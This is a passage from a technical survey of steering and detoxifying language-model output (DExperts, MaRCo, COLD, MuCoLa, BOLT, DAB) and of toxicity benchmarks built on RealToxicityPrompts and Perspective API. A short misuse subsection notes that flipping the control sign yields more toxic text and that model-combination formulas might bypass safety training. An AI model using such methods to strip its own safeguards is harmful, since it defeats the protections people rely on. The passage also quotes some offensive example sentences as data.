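| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

On neutral prompts, DExperts gave the strongest control of the methods compared. Its text had lower perplexity than GeDi's but much higher perplexity than unsteered GPT-2's. Experts with 774 million parameters, the same size as the base model, did better than experts with 124 million only on hostile prompts.

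Sampling from the positive expert alone worked better on negative prompts, at 43.8 percent, but this model tended to turn every text toward films, and its perplexity was much higher. It could also choose words outside GPT-2's nucleus, which probably accounts for part of its advantage, although Liu and colleagues didn't test DExperts without truncation on these prompts.

Steering with the anti-expert alone made only 4.4 percent of continuations positive after a negative prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that steering away from negative sentiment gives too little guidance toward positive sentiment, which fits with most non-negative text being neutral. This variant also ran at a lower strength, α = 2.0, so the missing expert may not explain the whole gap.

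Turning positive prompts negative was easier. DExperts succeeded 64 percent of the time and GeDi 60 percent, but GeDi's perplexity was much higher, at 84.1 compared with 45.9. Human judges rated the two methods similarly on sentiment but found GeDi's text much less fluent and relevant. Against each of the other baselines, they chose DExperts' text as more negative in 62 to 78 percent of comparisons. Liu and colleagues suspect that positive openings are easier to reverse than negative ones, though readers may find the sudden change odd.

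Two features of the experiment could make DExperts look better than it is. The sentiment classifier and the experts were trained on the same collection of film reviews, so the classifier may give higher scores to wording the experts learned. This is unlikely to explain the lead over GeDi, which did 1 to 2 percent worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on those reviews. PPLM was more clearly disadvantaged. It was too slow to tune separately for sentiment, so Liu and colleagues used the settings chosen for toxicity, including a step size of 0.20, nearly seven times the 0.03 that PPLM's developers had used for sentiment. Liu and colleagues attribute PPLM's high average perplexity to occasional degenerate texts, which such large steps could well cause.

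The DExperts paper concludes that combining language models directly works better than using them to estimate class probabilities. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022) gives evidence that language models are not generally better guides than classifiers. Its method, CAIF, reweights candidate tokens with an ordinary classifier, and it produced more positive text than DExperts at lower perplexity on both neutral and negative prompts. The outcome seems to depend on the classifier, the control strength and the truncation at least as much as on whether the guide is a language model.

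As the control strength α increased from −3.4 to 3.4, the text gradually became more positive, and perplexity rose toward both ends of the range. Liu and colleagues chose 3.2 because beyond that, each gain in sentiment came with a larger loss of fluency. A user who wanted a mildly friendly chatbot could choose a smaller value without retraining.

### Memory, vocabulary and misuse

DExperts needs three models in memory, and all three have to process every new token. An expert and anti-expert as large as the base model triple the total number of parameters, while two small ones add about a third.

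Dekoninck and colleagues reduce the running time with speculative sampling, in which one part of the formula proposes several tokens and the other models check them together. When the check rejects a token, the program draws a replacement so that the final distribution stays unchanged. In their tests, formulas that combined four model terms needed at most 1.44 model calls per token instead of 4. The reduction is smaller at higher control strengths, because the proposals match the combined distribution less often. They measured this for strengths up to 1, so DExperts at 3.2 would probably benefit less.

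As with GeDi, the models must share a vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. For each possible next byte, they add up the probabilities of all token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte. Every model then predicts over the same 256 options. They used two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has a different tokeniser. Generating text this way is slower because a token usually covers several bytes.

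The anti-expert also creates a risk of misuse. Detoxification with DExperts requires training a model to write toxic comments, and reversing the sign of α makes the base model's output more toxic. Liu and colleagues warn that controllable detoxification methods could be used to produce hateful or extremist text. Dekoninck and colleagues add that formulas for combining models might get around a model's safety training.

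### Rewriting sentences with MaRCo

DExperts can also rewrite an existing sentence. Liu and colleagues first tried this by replacing the base model with BART, a model trained to reconstruct damaged text, and steering it with the GPT-2 sentiment experts. BART received the original sentence, while the experts received only the new text generated so far. The outputs changed the sentiment but did not preserve the content well. A complaint about good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", and a sentence about cats playing with yarn ended with "rotten cereal".

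Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, improved on this by first locating the words that need to change. They fine-tuned one copy of BART on a million non-toxic comments and another on 100,000 toxic ones. MaRCo, short for "mask and replace with context", hides each word of the sentence in turn and compares what the two models predict in its place:

d = ½ · KL(P⁺ ‖ P⁻) + ½ · KL(P⁻ ‖ P⁺)

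A large d means that the models expect very different words there. MaRCo masks every position where d is more than 1.2 times the sentence's average, then writes a new sentence from:

softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

The base model reads the original sentence and tends to copy it, while the expert and anti-expert read the masked version. Where there is no mask, the expert and anti-expert usually make similar predictions, so the original word is kept. At a mask, their predictions can differ enough to outweigh the base model's tendency to copy. If they don't, the original word returns, so a harmless word can be masked without being changed. The separate weights α₁ and α₂ allow finer adjustment than DExperts' single α, but features common to the expert and anti-expert cancel fully only when the weights are equal.

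MaRCo can detect offensive uses of ordinary words. In the sentence "because ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", an allusion to slavery, it replaced "cotton" with "up". Two earlier systems, CondBERT and ParaGeDi, left the word in place. CondBERT uses a classifier's word weights to decide what to replace, and ParaGeDi steers a paraphrasing model with GeDi's method.

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo, CondBERT and ParaGeDi on microaggressions (brief, often indirect insults), offensive social media posts, and hate speech written to fool a classifier. On microaggressions, MaRCo reduced the average automatic toxicity score from 0.272 to 0.141, while CondBERT reduced it to 0.148 and ParaGeDi to 0.172. MaRCo's perplexity was 39.1, compared with 88.7 for CondBERT. Across the three datasets, human judges chose MaRCo's version as less toxic 2.2 times as often as they chose CondBERT's.

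The human ratings are better evidence than the small gap in automatic scores. On microaggressions, Hallinan and colleagues tried 648 combinations of settings for MaRCo and only two for CondBERT, and chose those with the best automatic scores. The scorer was also trained on the same comment dataset as the expert and anti-expert.

MaRCo can also change a sentence's meaning. It turned "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" into "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong", which is a different claim. The standard measure of preserved meaning compares the rewrite with the whole original, so removing an insult lowers the score just as losing any other content does. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that separating the toxic part of a sentence from the rest is difficult, and that rewriting may minimise what marginalised people say.

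## Energy functions and Langevin sampling over whole texts

DExperts, GeDi and FUDGE choose one token at a time and never revise earlier ones. This works badly for some requirements, such as a fixed ending. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, give the example of a story that begins "Arnold was scared of cats" and must end "Arnold dumped his girlfriend", with one sentence missing in between. Given only the opening, GPT-2 wrote that Arnold was afraid of the dark, which doesn't explain the ending. Required words cause similar trouble, which NADO and GeLaTo reduce by predicting at each token whether the finished text will contain them. Energy-based methods instead score a complete draft and can revise any part of it.

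### Energies and the Metropolis rule

An energy function E gives every complete text x a number, and lower is better. It is usually a weighted sum:

E(x) = −λ₀ · log p(x) + λ₁ · E₁(x) + λ₂ · E₂(x) + …

The first term is low when the base model gives the text a high probability. Each of the others is low when the text meets one requirement, and the weights λ set how much each term counts. The energy defines a distribution over texts:

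p_E(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts. If both weights are 1 and the only requirement is −log p(a|x), then exp(−E(x)) equals p(x) · p(a|x), and by Bayes' rule the distribution is p(x|a). Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so the distribution is also a product of experts, as Hinton defined it.

Nobody can compute Z, but comparing two texts doesn't require it. If their energies are 2 and 3, the first is e⁻² / e⁻³ = e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the second. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods use such ratios. They start from a draft, propose a change, and either accept it or keep the old draft. Under the Metropolis rule, the program always accepts a change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises it by d with probability exp(−d). It therefore accepts a move from the first text to the second with probability e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, and always accepts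 the move back. If these were the only two texts, the program would eventually spend 73 percent of its time on the first and 27 percent on the second, which matches their probability ratio of 2.7 to 1.

This calculation assumes symmetric proposals, meaning that the program is as likely to propose the second text from the first as the reverse. The Metropolis–Hastings rule corrects for proposals that are not symmetric. If q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, the program accepts x′ with probability:

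min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x|x′) / q(x′|x))

The difficulty is finding good proposals. Swapping random words nearly always ruins a sentence, and Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) note in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* that a sampler working this way would reject almost every proposal.

### Mix and Match: proposals from BERT

*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) takes its proposals from BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. The program hides one token at a random position, draws a replacement from BERT's predictions, and accepts or rejects it using the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Suppose BERT gives "fine" a probability of 0.5 at that position and "great" 0.2, and the two versions of the text have equal energy. The program always accepts a change from "fine" to "great" but accepts the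 reverse only 40 percent of the time, because BERT proposes "fine" more often.

For sentiment, the energy adds a classifier's −log p(positive|x) to a fluency score, also from BERT, that measures how well each word fits its surroundings. A draft starts as the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, and the program goes over every position 8 to 15 times, depending on the task. Because the method needs no gradients, any scoring tool can supply a term in the energy. The classifier needs no training on prefixes because it sees only complete drafts.

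With 20-token texts, the classifier in the energy function detected the requested sentiment in 96.3 percent of Mix and Match's texts and 74.5 percent of PPLM's. A separate classifier detected it in 65.9 and 57.6 percent, respectively. Most of Mix and Match's apparent lead therefore came from wording that raised the score from the classifier guiding the search.

Human judges preferred Mix and Match to PPLM for fluency in 71.1 percent of comparisons at 12 tokens, 62.9 percent at 20 and 46.7 percent at 50. PPLM scored better on GPT-2 perplexity at every length, while Mix and Match scored better under BERT. Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that such measures are biased toward text from the same kind of model.

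The method is well suited to small edits. With an extra term that counts changed words, it turned a restaurant review's "among the worst" into "among the finest" and left the rest of the clause unchanged. It changed two or three words per sentence on average, fewer than the two earlier systems in the comparison. Making so few changes was a drawback in making informal text formal, because the method often left emoticons and stray symbols in place.

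### COLD: revising a soft text with gradients

COLD uses gradients to improve every position in a text at once. Ordinary text has no gradient because words are discrete, with nothing between "fine" and "great", so COLD revises a soft text in which each position holds a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A position can then be mostly "fine" and partly "great". With GPT-2's vocabulary, ten positions take about half a million logits.

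The program starts from the logits of ordinary greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and repeatedly applies this update:

ỹ ← ỹ − η · ∇E(ỹ) + ε

Here ỹ is the soft text, η is the step size and ε is random noise. The noise, which PPLM leaves out, keeps the updates from converging on a single low-energy text. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, in theory produces samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−E), given the right amount of noise and gradually smaller steps. COLD takes 2,000 steps and lowers the noise level from 1 to 0.01.

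Qin and colleagues build their energies from three kinds of term. The fluency term compares each soft token with GPT-2's prediction for that position:

f_LM(ỹ) = Σ_t Σ_v p_LM(v | ỹ_<t) · log softmax(ỹ_t)(v)

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary, and GPT-2 takes the earlier soft tokens as input in the form of blended word embeddings, much as in PPLM. A second language model, trained to predict text from right to left, adds a matching term so that later words can influence earlier ones.

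The future-context term is the log-probability GPT-2 assigns to a fixed ending given the draft. In "The ___ has eight legs", its gradient pushes the blank toward words like "spider". The third term measures n-gram overlap, the number of words or short phrases the draft shares with a list of keywords or a reference text. It is a smoothed version of BLEU, because BLEU has no useful gradient.

The last step turns the soft text back into words. Taking the highest logit at each position often gives clumsy sentences, so the program works from left to right, choosing from GPT-2's k most likely tokens the one with the highest logit in the soft text. In the story task, k was 2, although the program could also choose keywords from the ending. The soft text therefore guides a fairly conservative left-to-right decoder. Raising k from 2 to 100 lowered human ratings of grammar from 4.38 to 3.80 out of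 5 and did not make the stories more coherent overall.

### What COLD achieved

For the story about Arnold, COLD wrote "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which is missing an article but connects the two sentences. Human judges rated 200 such stories for overall coherence on a five-point scale. COLD scored 2.96, DeLorean, an earlier gradient method by some of the same researchers, scored 2.87, and plain GPT-2 scored 2.70. COLD's lead over plain GPT-2 is small, given that plain GPT-2 saw only the opening.

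COLD also generated 16 drafts per story and chose among them by perplexity. The paper tests the effects of the energy terms and the value of k, but not of this selection, so it is unclear how much the sampling itself contributed. Removing the future-context term raised the grammar rating from 4.17 to 4.61 but lowered coherence from 2.83 to 2.77, which suggests that the terms conflict with one another.

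Another task was to rewrite a story's ending after a change earlier in the story, keeping as much of the original as possible. In one story, Jon finds a crystal at a pawn shop and buys it for three thousand dollars. In the new version he sells some antiques there, and COLD wrote that he "bought a thousand dollars' worth of gold". On a three-point scale, judges rated COLD and DeLorean almost equally for preserving the original (1.82 and 1.81) and rated COLD higher for coherence (2.12 to 1.92).

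Mix and Match did poorly on this task and mostly left the old ending in place. Qin and colleagues explain that it gets stuck near its starting text. Changing one word at a time often produces a half-revised sentence that makes little sense. If that sentence's energy is 8 points higher than the original's, the program accepts the first change only about once in 3,000 symmetric proposals.

In the third task, each sentence had to contain a given set of words in their exact form. COLD included 94.5 percent of the words, compared with 91.0 percent for NeuroLogic, a search method designed to include required words. Human raters found NeuroLogic's sentences more fluent, scoring them 2.53 out of 3, compared with 2.07 for COLD's.

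### MuCoLa: thresholds instead of weights

The weights in COLD's energy have to be set by hand. For the story task they were 0.3 and 0.2 for the two fluency terms, 0.48 for the future context and 0.02 for the keywords. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, object that such weights are hard to tune when the terms have different scales. They add that a weighted energy keeps pulling a text toward the attribute even when the text already has it, and so pulls it away from what the base model would write.

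Their method, MuCoLa, asks for a sample from the base model that passes certain thresholds, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. If f_i measures a violation and ε_i is its threshold, the energy is:

E(x) = −log p(x) + Σ λ_i · (f_i(x) − ε_i)

The multipliers λ_i are no longer constants. After each step the program updates them:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + α · (f_i(x) − ε_i))

If the threshold is 0.1 and the draft scores 0.6, the multiplier grows by 0.5α per step, giving the requirement more weight. Once the score falls below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks toward zero, leaving only the base model's term. The ideal result is the base model's distribution restricted to acceptable texts, which is also NADO's target.

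MuCoLa also replaces the logits with embeddings, so with GPT2-Large each position holds a vector of 1,280 numbers instead of about 50,000 logits. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the logit version ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens even on the largest graphics card, while MuCoLa could handle 500. After every noisy gradient step, MuCoLa moves each vector to the nearest token embedding. Without this projection, most low-energy solutions were garbled.

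The classifier has to accept the base model's embeddings as input, so ready-made classifiers don't work without retraining. Language models can supply constraints too. One version of MuCoLa requires the text to be more probable after a prompt describing positive sentiment than after one describing negative sentiment. This version needs no training, and three classifiers labeled 87 to 93 percent of its texts positive.

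The best version of MuCoLa used two sentiment classifiers at once, one trained on film reviews and the other on Yelp reviews of businesses. For 20-token texts, it scored 93.7, 91.0 and 96.0 percent on the three evaluation classifiers, while DExperts scored 91.2, 83.4 and 95.4 percent. Its perplexity was 28.9, compared with 55.4 for DExperts. But DExperts was trained only on the film reviews. With a single classifier trained on the same reviews, MuCoLa scored 84.6, 77.5 and 88.0 percent, so the extra data seems to explain its lead in control but not its lower perplexity.

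To measure toxicity, Kumar and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The highest toxicity score per prompt averaged 0.308 for MuCoLa and 0.302 for DExperts. At least one continuation was toxic for 8.8 percent of prompts with MuCoLa and 11.8 percent with DExperts. MuCoLa's perplexity was again lower, at 29.9 compared with 38.2 for DExperts.

Thresholds do not help when requirements conflict. When the text had to be positive but include a typically negative word, or the reverse, MuCoLa failed about 90 percent of the time. Many of its 50-token texts also ended in repetition. Kumar and colleagues expected this because the method searches for highly probable text, which is often repetitive.

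### Problems with sampling between words

COLD and MuCoLa use a sampler designed for continuous quantities, and Du and colleagues show that neither samples from its intended distribution. COLD's updates treat every point in the continuous space as a possible outcome, including blends that correspond to no text. The share of probability near a given sentence therefore depends on the energy of all the meaningless points around it.

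MuCoLa returns to real tokens after each step, but it uses only the gradient of the energy at those tokens, which doesn't determine the energy itself. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the gradient is zero at both. If their energies are equal, each token should appear half the time. If one token's energy is 3 points higher, that token should appear about 5 percent of the time. MuCoLa makes the same moves in both cases, so it produces the tokens in the same proportions.

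Du and colleagues tested this on a toy language with two words, for which they could compute the correct distribution. COLD was far from it. MuCoLa never matched it but came fairly close at some step sizes, which may be why it does better than COLD on real text.

A Metropolis–Hastings test would normally correct such errors. For MuCoLa, the test would require the probability that a noisy step lands closest to a particular embedding, which is an integral in over a thousand dimensions. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) avoids the integral by assuming that the regions around all embeddings are equally large, which Du and colleagues call unrealistic for real language models. They instead score every embedding by its distance from the point where the gradient step ends and draw a token according to those scores. This makes the probability of each proposal easy to compute, so the program can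 apply the test. In their experiments, samplers with the correct target generally produced more fluent text and satisfied the requirements better.

Even a correct sampler can be too slow. Its mixing time is the number of steps it needs to get close to the target distribution from any starting text, and a few hundred or even a few thousand steps may not be enough. Kumar and colleagues use at most 250 steps and cite evidence that sampling over logits mixes slowly.

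Both methods also fix the number of tokens in advance. COLD generated 10 or 20 tokens and then used GPT-2 to finish the sentence, so the energy function never scored the final words.

### BOLT: tuning a bias and decoding again

A soft text can change at one position without the words after it adapting. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, avoid this by leaving the writing to the base model. They add an adjustable bias to its logits at each position t:

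logits_t = base model's logits_t + (1 − t/L) · bias_t

L is the length of the text. The weight decreases along the text because the effects of earlier biases carry over to later tokens. For example, if a bias changes the third word, the model predicts the fourth from the new third word. The base model writes a complete draft with these biases, always taking the top token, and the program computes the draft's energy. The program then adjusts all the biases by gradient descent and has the model rewrite the text, repeating both steps until the draft meets the requirement or the program reaches a limit.

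As in PPLM, the gradient can't pass through the choice of a token. BOLT uses a straight-through estimator, which feeds the chosen token to the model but computes the gradient as though the continuous logits had been passed in unchanged. This gradient is also an approximation, but the model's input always consists of real tokens.

Human judges chose BOLT's text as the most fluent in 74.4 percent of sentiment comparisons, versus 15.6 percent for Mix and Match and 10.0 percent for MuCoLa. Given the prompt "The chicken", MuCoLa produced "is a perfect, and very, very, very, very", while BOLT produced text praising chicken skin as a source of protein. MuCoLa controlled sentiment somewhat better, since judges found the intended sentiment in 65.0 percent of its texts and 56.7 percent of BOLT's.

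BOLT's texts had lower automatic toxicity scores than MuCoLa's and COLD's, but human raters found little difference between the three. The highest score per prompt averaged 0.265 for BOLT, 0.309 for MuCoLa and 0.340 for COLD, while people labelled 15.5, 16.0 and 16.9 percent of the texts as toxic, respectively.

BOLT still has weights to tune, and Liu, Khalifa and Wang acknowledge that it struggles with more than three required words. On CommonGen, which required 4.5 words on average, it included 99.2 percent of them, but its perplexity was 34.6, higher than COLD's 18.6 and MuCoLa's 25.9. Including every word took many rounds of updates, and by then the biases had disrupted the language model's predictions.

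### Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing

In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) attribute BOLT's remaining problems to its continuous biases. Small updates to these biases often leave the top token at a position unchanged. Over 50 rounds, BOLT changed fewer and fewer words per round while its perplexity got worse.

Their method, DAB, guides the base model with a second sequence of real tokens, the bias tokens B. It aims at a joint distribution over the response Y and B, given the prompt X:

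P(Y, B | X) ∝ P_LM(Y | X, B) · exp(f(B | X))

The function f is high when the bias tokens satisfy the requirement. The bias tokens don't have to form a fluent sentence, because the user never sees them. DAB alternates between the two sequences:

1. The base model writes a draft, and the program copies it into B.
2. For each position, the gradient of f estimates how much each alternative token would help. The program draws a new bias token according to these estimates, from the 250 tokens the base model considers most likely there.
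3. The base model writes the text again. At each position, the program lowers a token's logit in proportion to the squared distance between its embedding and that of the bias token.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for 20 rounds, and keeps the draft with the highest f.

If the draft is "The film was fine" and the new bias token is "great", step 3 favours "great" and words with similar embeddings, but the base model's logits still affect the choice. DAB also scales the penalties to the size of those logits, so one setting works across contexts. It computes the gradient at the finished draft without backpropagating through generation, which makes it more than twice as fast as BOLT.

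DAB uses ideas from MCMC but is not an exact sampler. It approximates the step that draws the bias sequence B, has no acceptance test, always picks the highest-scoring token when generating text, and keeps only the best draft.

The table shows Pynadath and Zhang's results, with perplexity in brackets. The sentiment column gives the average probability of positive sentiment according to a classifier that was trained on different data than the steering classifier. The toxicity columns cover 1,000 prompts.

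| Method | Positive sentiment | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic texts | Keyword included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.670 (15.9) | 0.266 (38.9) | 10.2% | 100% (242.0) |
| MuCoLa | 0.899 (34.8) | 0.269 (58.0) | 7.6% | 100% (475.3) |
| BOLT | 0.878 (9.9) | 0.264 (27.3) | 6.8% | 99.1% (32.0) |
| DAB | 0.975 (11.8) | 0.211 (25.6) | 6.8% | 99.0% (23.4) |

DAB clearly improved sentiment control, with little loss of fluency compared with BOLT. It lowered average maximum toxicity, the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation averaged over prompts, from 0.264 to 0.211, but the share of toxic texts was the same as BOLT's. With keywords, DAB's main advantage was lower perplexity. Its texts were only marginally closer than BOLT's to reference sentences that used the keywords sensibly, with similarity scores of 0.8303 and 0.8291.

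These results depend on automatic measures, and the older methods' scores vary widely between papers. COLD's perplexity on keyword control is 242.0 here and 15.9 in the BOLT paper, which used the same number of topics and keywords. Comparisons within one table are safer than across papers, but a gap this large suggests that the settings matter about as much as the method. Pynadath and Zhang also tested only one requirement at a time, although combining several was a large part of the original case for energy functions.

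### Energies for chat models

The difficulties with continuous updates reappear in larger models. SEA applies Langevin updates to the logits of a chat model's reply, using a reward model as the energy function. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested it on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Another language model rated SEA's replies 7.34 for helpfulness, compared with 8.03 for the unsteered model's. Generating 64 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward scored 8.67. Lin and Zhang attribute SEA's low score to the incoherent text that results from updating logits directly. Their own method uses the reward model's gradient only to choose single tokens where the chat model is uncertain, and the chat model generates the rest.

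*C3TG*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, also uses an energy over whole texts, but without gradient sampling. The energy sums each attribute's distance from its target and adds a penalty for disturbing attributes that should stay the same. A Llama 2 model turns these scores into an instruction, such as to add humour while keeping the theme of courage, and the text is rewritten until the energy is low enough. In the paper's example, two rewrites lower the energy of a sentence about life as a journey from 1.225 to 0.565.

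## Measuring toxicity with prompts and an automatic classifier

The toxicity scores in the previous section come from tests in which a model continues prompts and an automatic classifier scores the continuations. The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection by Gehman and colleagues. The usual classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments.

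### Collecting the prompts

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. It contains about 8 million web documents that Reddit users linked to in reasonably popular posts. The researchers split the documents into sentences, scored each sentence with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 toxicity scale. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, because toxic text is fairly rare online.

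They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. After they removed non-English and very long text, about 99,000 prompts remained, averaging 12 tokens. Half of the original sentences had scored at least 0.5, but only 22 percent of the prompts did, since the toxicity was usually in only one half of the sentence. Many later studies use only the non-toxic prompts, often a sample of 10,000, to test whether a model produces toxic text without provocation.

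The second halves of the sentences are a poor baseline for human writing. *GLaM* notes that the way the sentences were sampled makes people's continuations of harmless prompts look relatively toxic.

### Two measures of toxicity

For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Gehman and colleagues report average maximum toxicity, which is the mean of the prompts' highest scores, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the average maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the toxicity probability is one third.

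| Model | Average maximum, toxic prompts | Average maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2 in this test, but the two were almost equally toxic. Gehman and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. They tested GPT-3 without OpenAI's content filter, according to the Allen Institute for AI's project page. CTRL with its Wikipedia code was much less toxic than the other models when it wrote without a prompt, but this advantage nearly disappeared when it continued text from the web.

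For 327 of the prompts, every model produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. These models included the versions of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues had tried to detoxify. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training text and found that 4.3 percent of its documents, roughly 340,000, were toxic. The rate in OpenWebText was lower, at 2.1 percent, although OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities and OpenWebText was not filtered this way. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned.

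The training text directly affects how toxic the output is. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the most toxic web documents, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77.

### What the toxicity probability means

A toxicity probability of 0.50 does not mean that half of a model's continuations are toxic. It means that half of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation has the same chance q of being toxic, independently of the others, then:

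toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − q)²⁵

For a toxicity probability of 0.52, slightly above GPT-3's, q is 1 − 0.48^(1/25), or about 2.9 percent. The same model would get very different results with other numbers of continuations:

| Continuations per prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The figure of 2.9 percent is the lowest average rate consistent with a toxicity probability of 0.52, because real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, and these differences raise the average. Suppose half of the prompts lead to toxic text 10 percent of the time and the other half 0.5 percent of the time. The toxicity probability is still about 0.52, but just over 5 percent of all continuations are toxic.

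Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of texts generated. For GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, which took 14 seconds per continuation, and 25 with the other methods. Unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 over 25 continuations would be between 0.23 and 0.48 over 10, depending on how much the prompts differ. The comparison therefore favors PPLM by an unknown amount.

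HELM, Stanford's large benchmark for language models, uses five continuations per prompt. Its main toxicity measure is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that are toxic, which doesn't automatically rise with more continuations.

### How Perspective API scores text

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and separate scores for attributes such as insults, threats and profanity. In 2020, its toxicity model was a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites.

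A score of 0.8 is supposed to mean that 8 in 10 readers would find the text toxic. The score measures likelihood rather than severity, so a mild insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Average maximum toxicity therefore measures the classifier's average confidence that each prompt's highest-scoring continuation is toxic.

Even as a probability, the score is hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how common toxic texts are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. There, 90 percent of texts that score 0.9 would be toxic. If only 3 percent of a model's texts are toxic, then by Bayes' rule this falls to about 22 percent, assuming that scores are distributed as before within the toxic and non-toxic groups. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.5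 percent, it falls to about 4 percent.

The classifier was also trained on human comments, not language model output. To check its accuracy, three of the researchers behind RealToxicityPrompts rated 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. Their ratings agreed with Perspective API's on 88 percent of the web documents and 80 percent of the GPT-2 texts. The correlation between their ratings and its scores was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts.

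People also disagree about what is toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic, a difference that a single toxicity score can't reflect.

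### Unannounced changes to the classifier

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective API several times, often without telling its users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the highest quarter of the scale, about 5,000 still scored in that range.

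Many of the changes corrected errors. The prompt "Are you developing an IoT product" scored 0.78 in 2020 and now scored 0.02, while prompts with misspelled obscenities went from low scores to high ones. A new model probably accounts for much of this. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that reads text byte by byte, which makes it better at recognising disguised and misspelled words. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million human-labelled records.

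Updating the classifier makes old and new scores incomparable, even if the update improves its accuracy. In late 2022, researchers introduced a detoxification method called UDDIA and compared it with other methods using scores copied from the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, and they found no announcement that would explain the change. The other methods' scores changed by different amounts, and UDDIA looked worse relative to them than it had in the published comparison.

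Pozzobon and colleagues rescored HELM's 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking as a result. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

Rescoring only the continuations can make a model seem less likely to produce toxic text in response to toxic prompts, because the newer classifier rates many of the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 as harmless. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the toxicity measures rose, especially for toxic prompts. They recommend rescoring everything at the same time, recording the date and publishing the generated texts.

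### Training and testing on similar labels

Many detoxification methods use toxicity labels closely related to those used to train Perspective API. PPLM's toxicity classifier and the DExperts models were trained on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions, with human labels collected under a similar scheme. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API itself to choose the non-toxic documents for further training GPT-2, and then to score the results.

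A method can therefore score well by learning the classifier's mistakes. If the annotators behind both sets of labels tended to mark swearing as toxic and miss polite contempt, a model that learned to avoid swearing would score well even if its output became more contemptuous. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors go undetected when the same tool supplies the training labels and scores the result.

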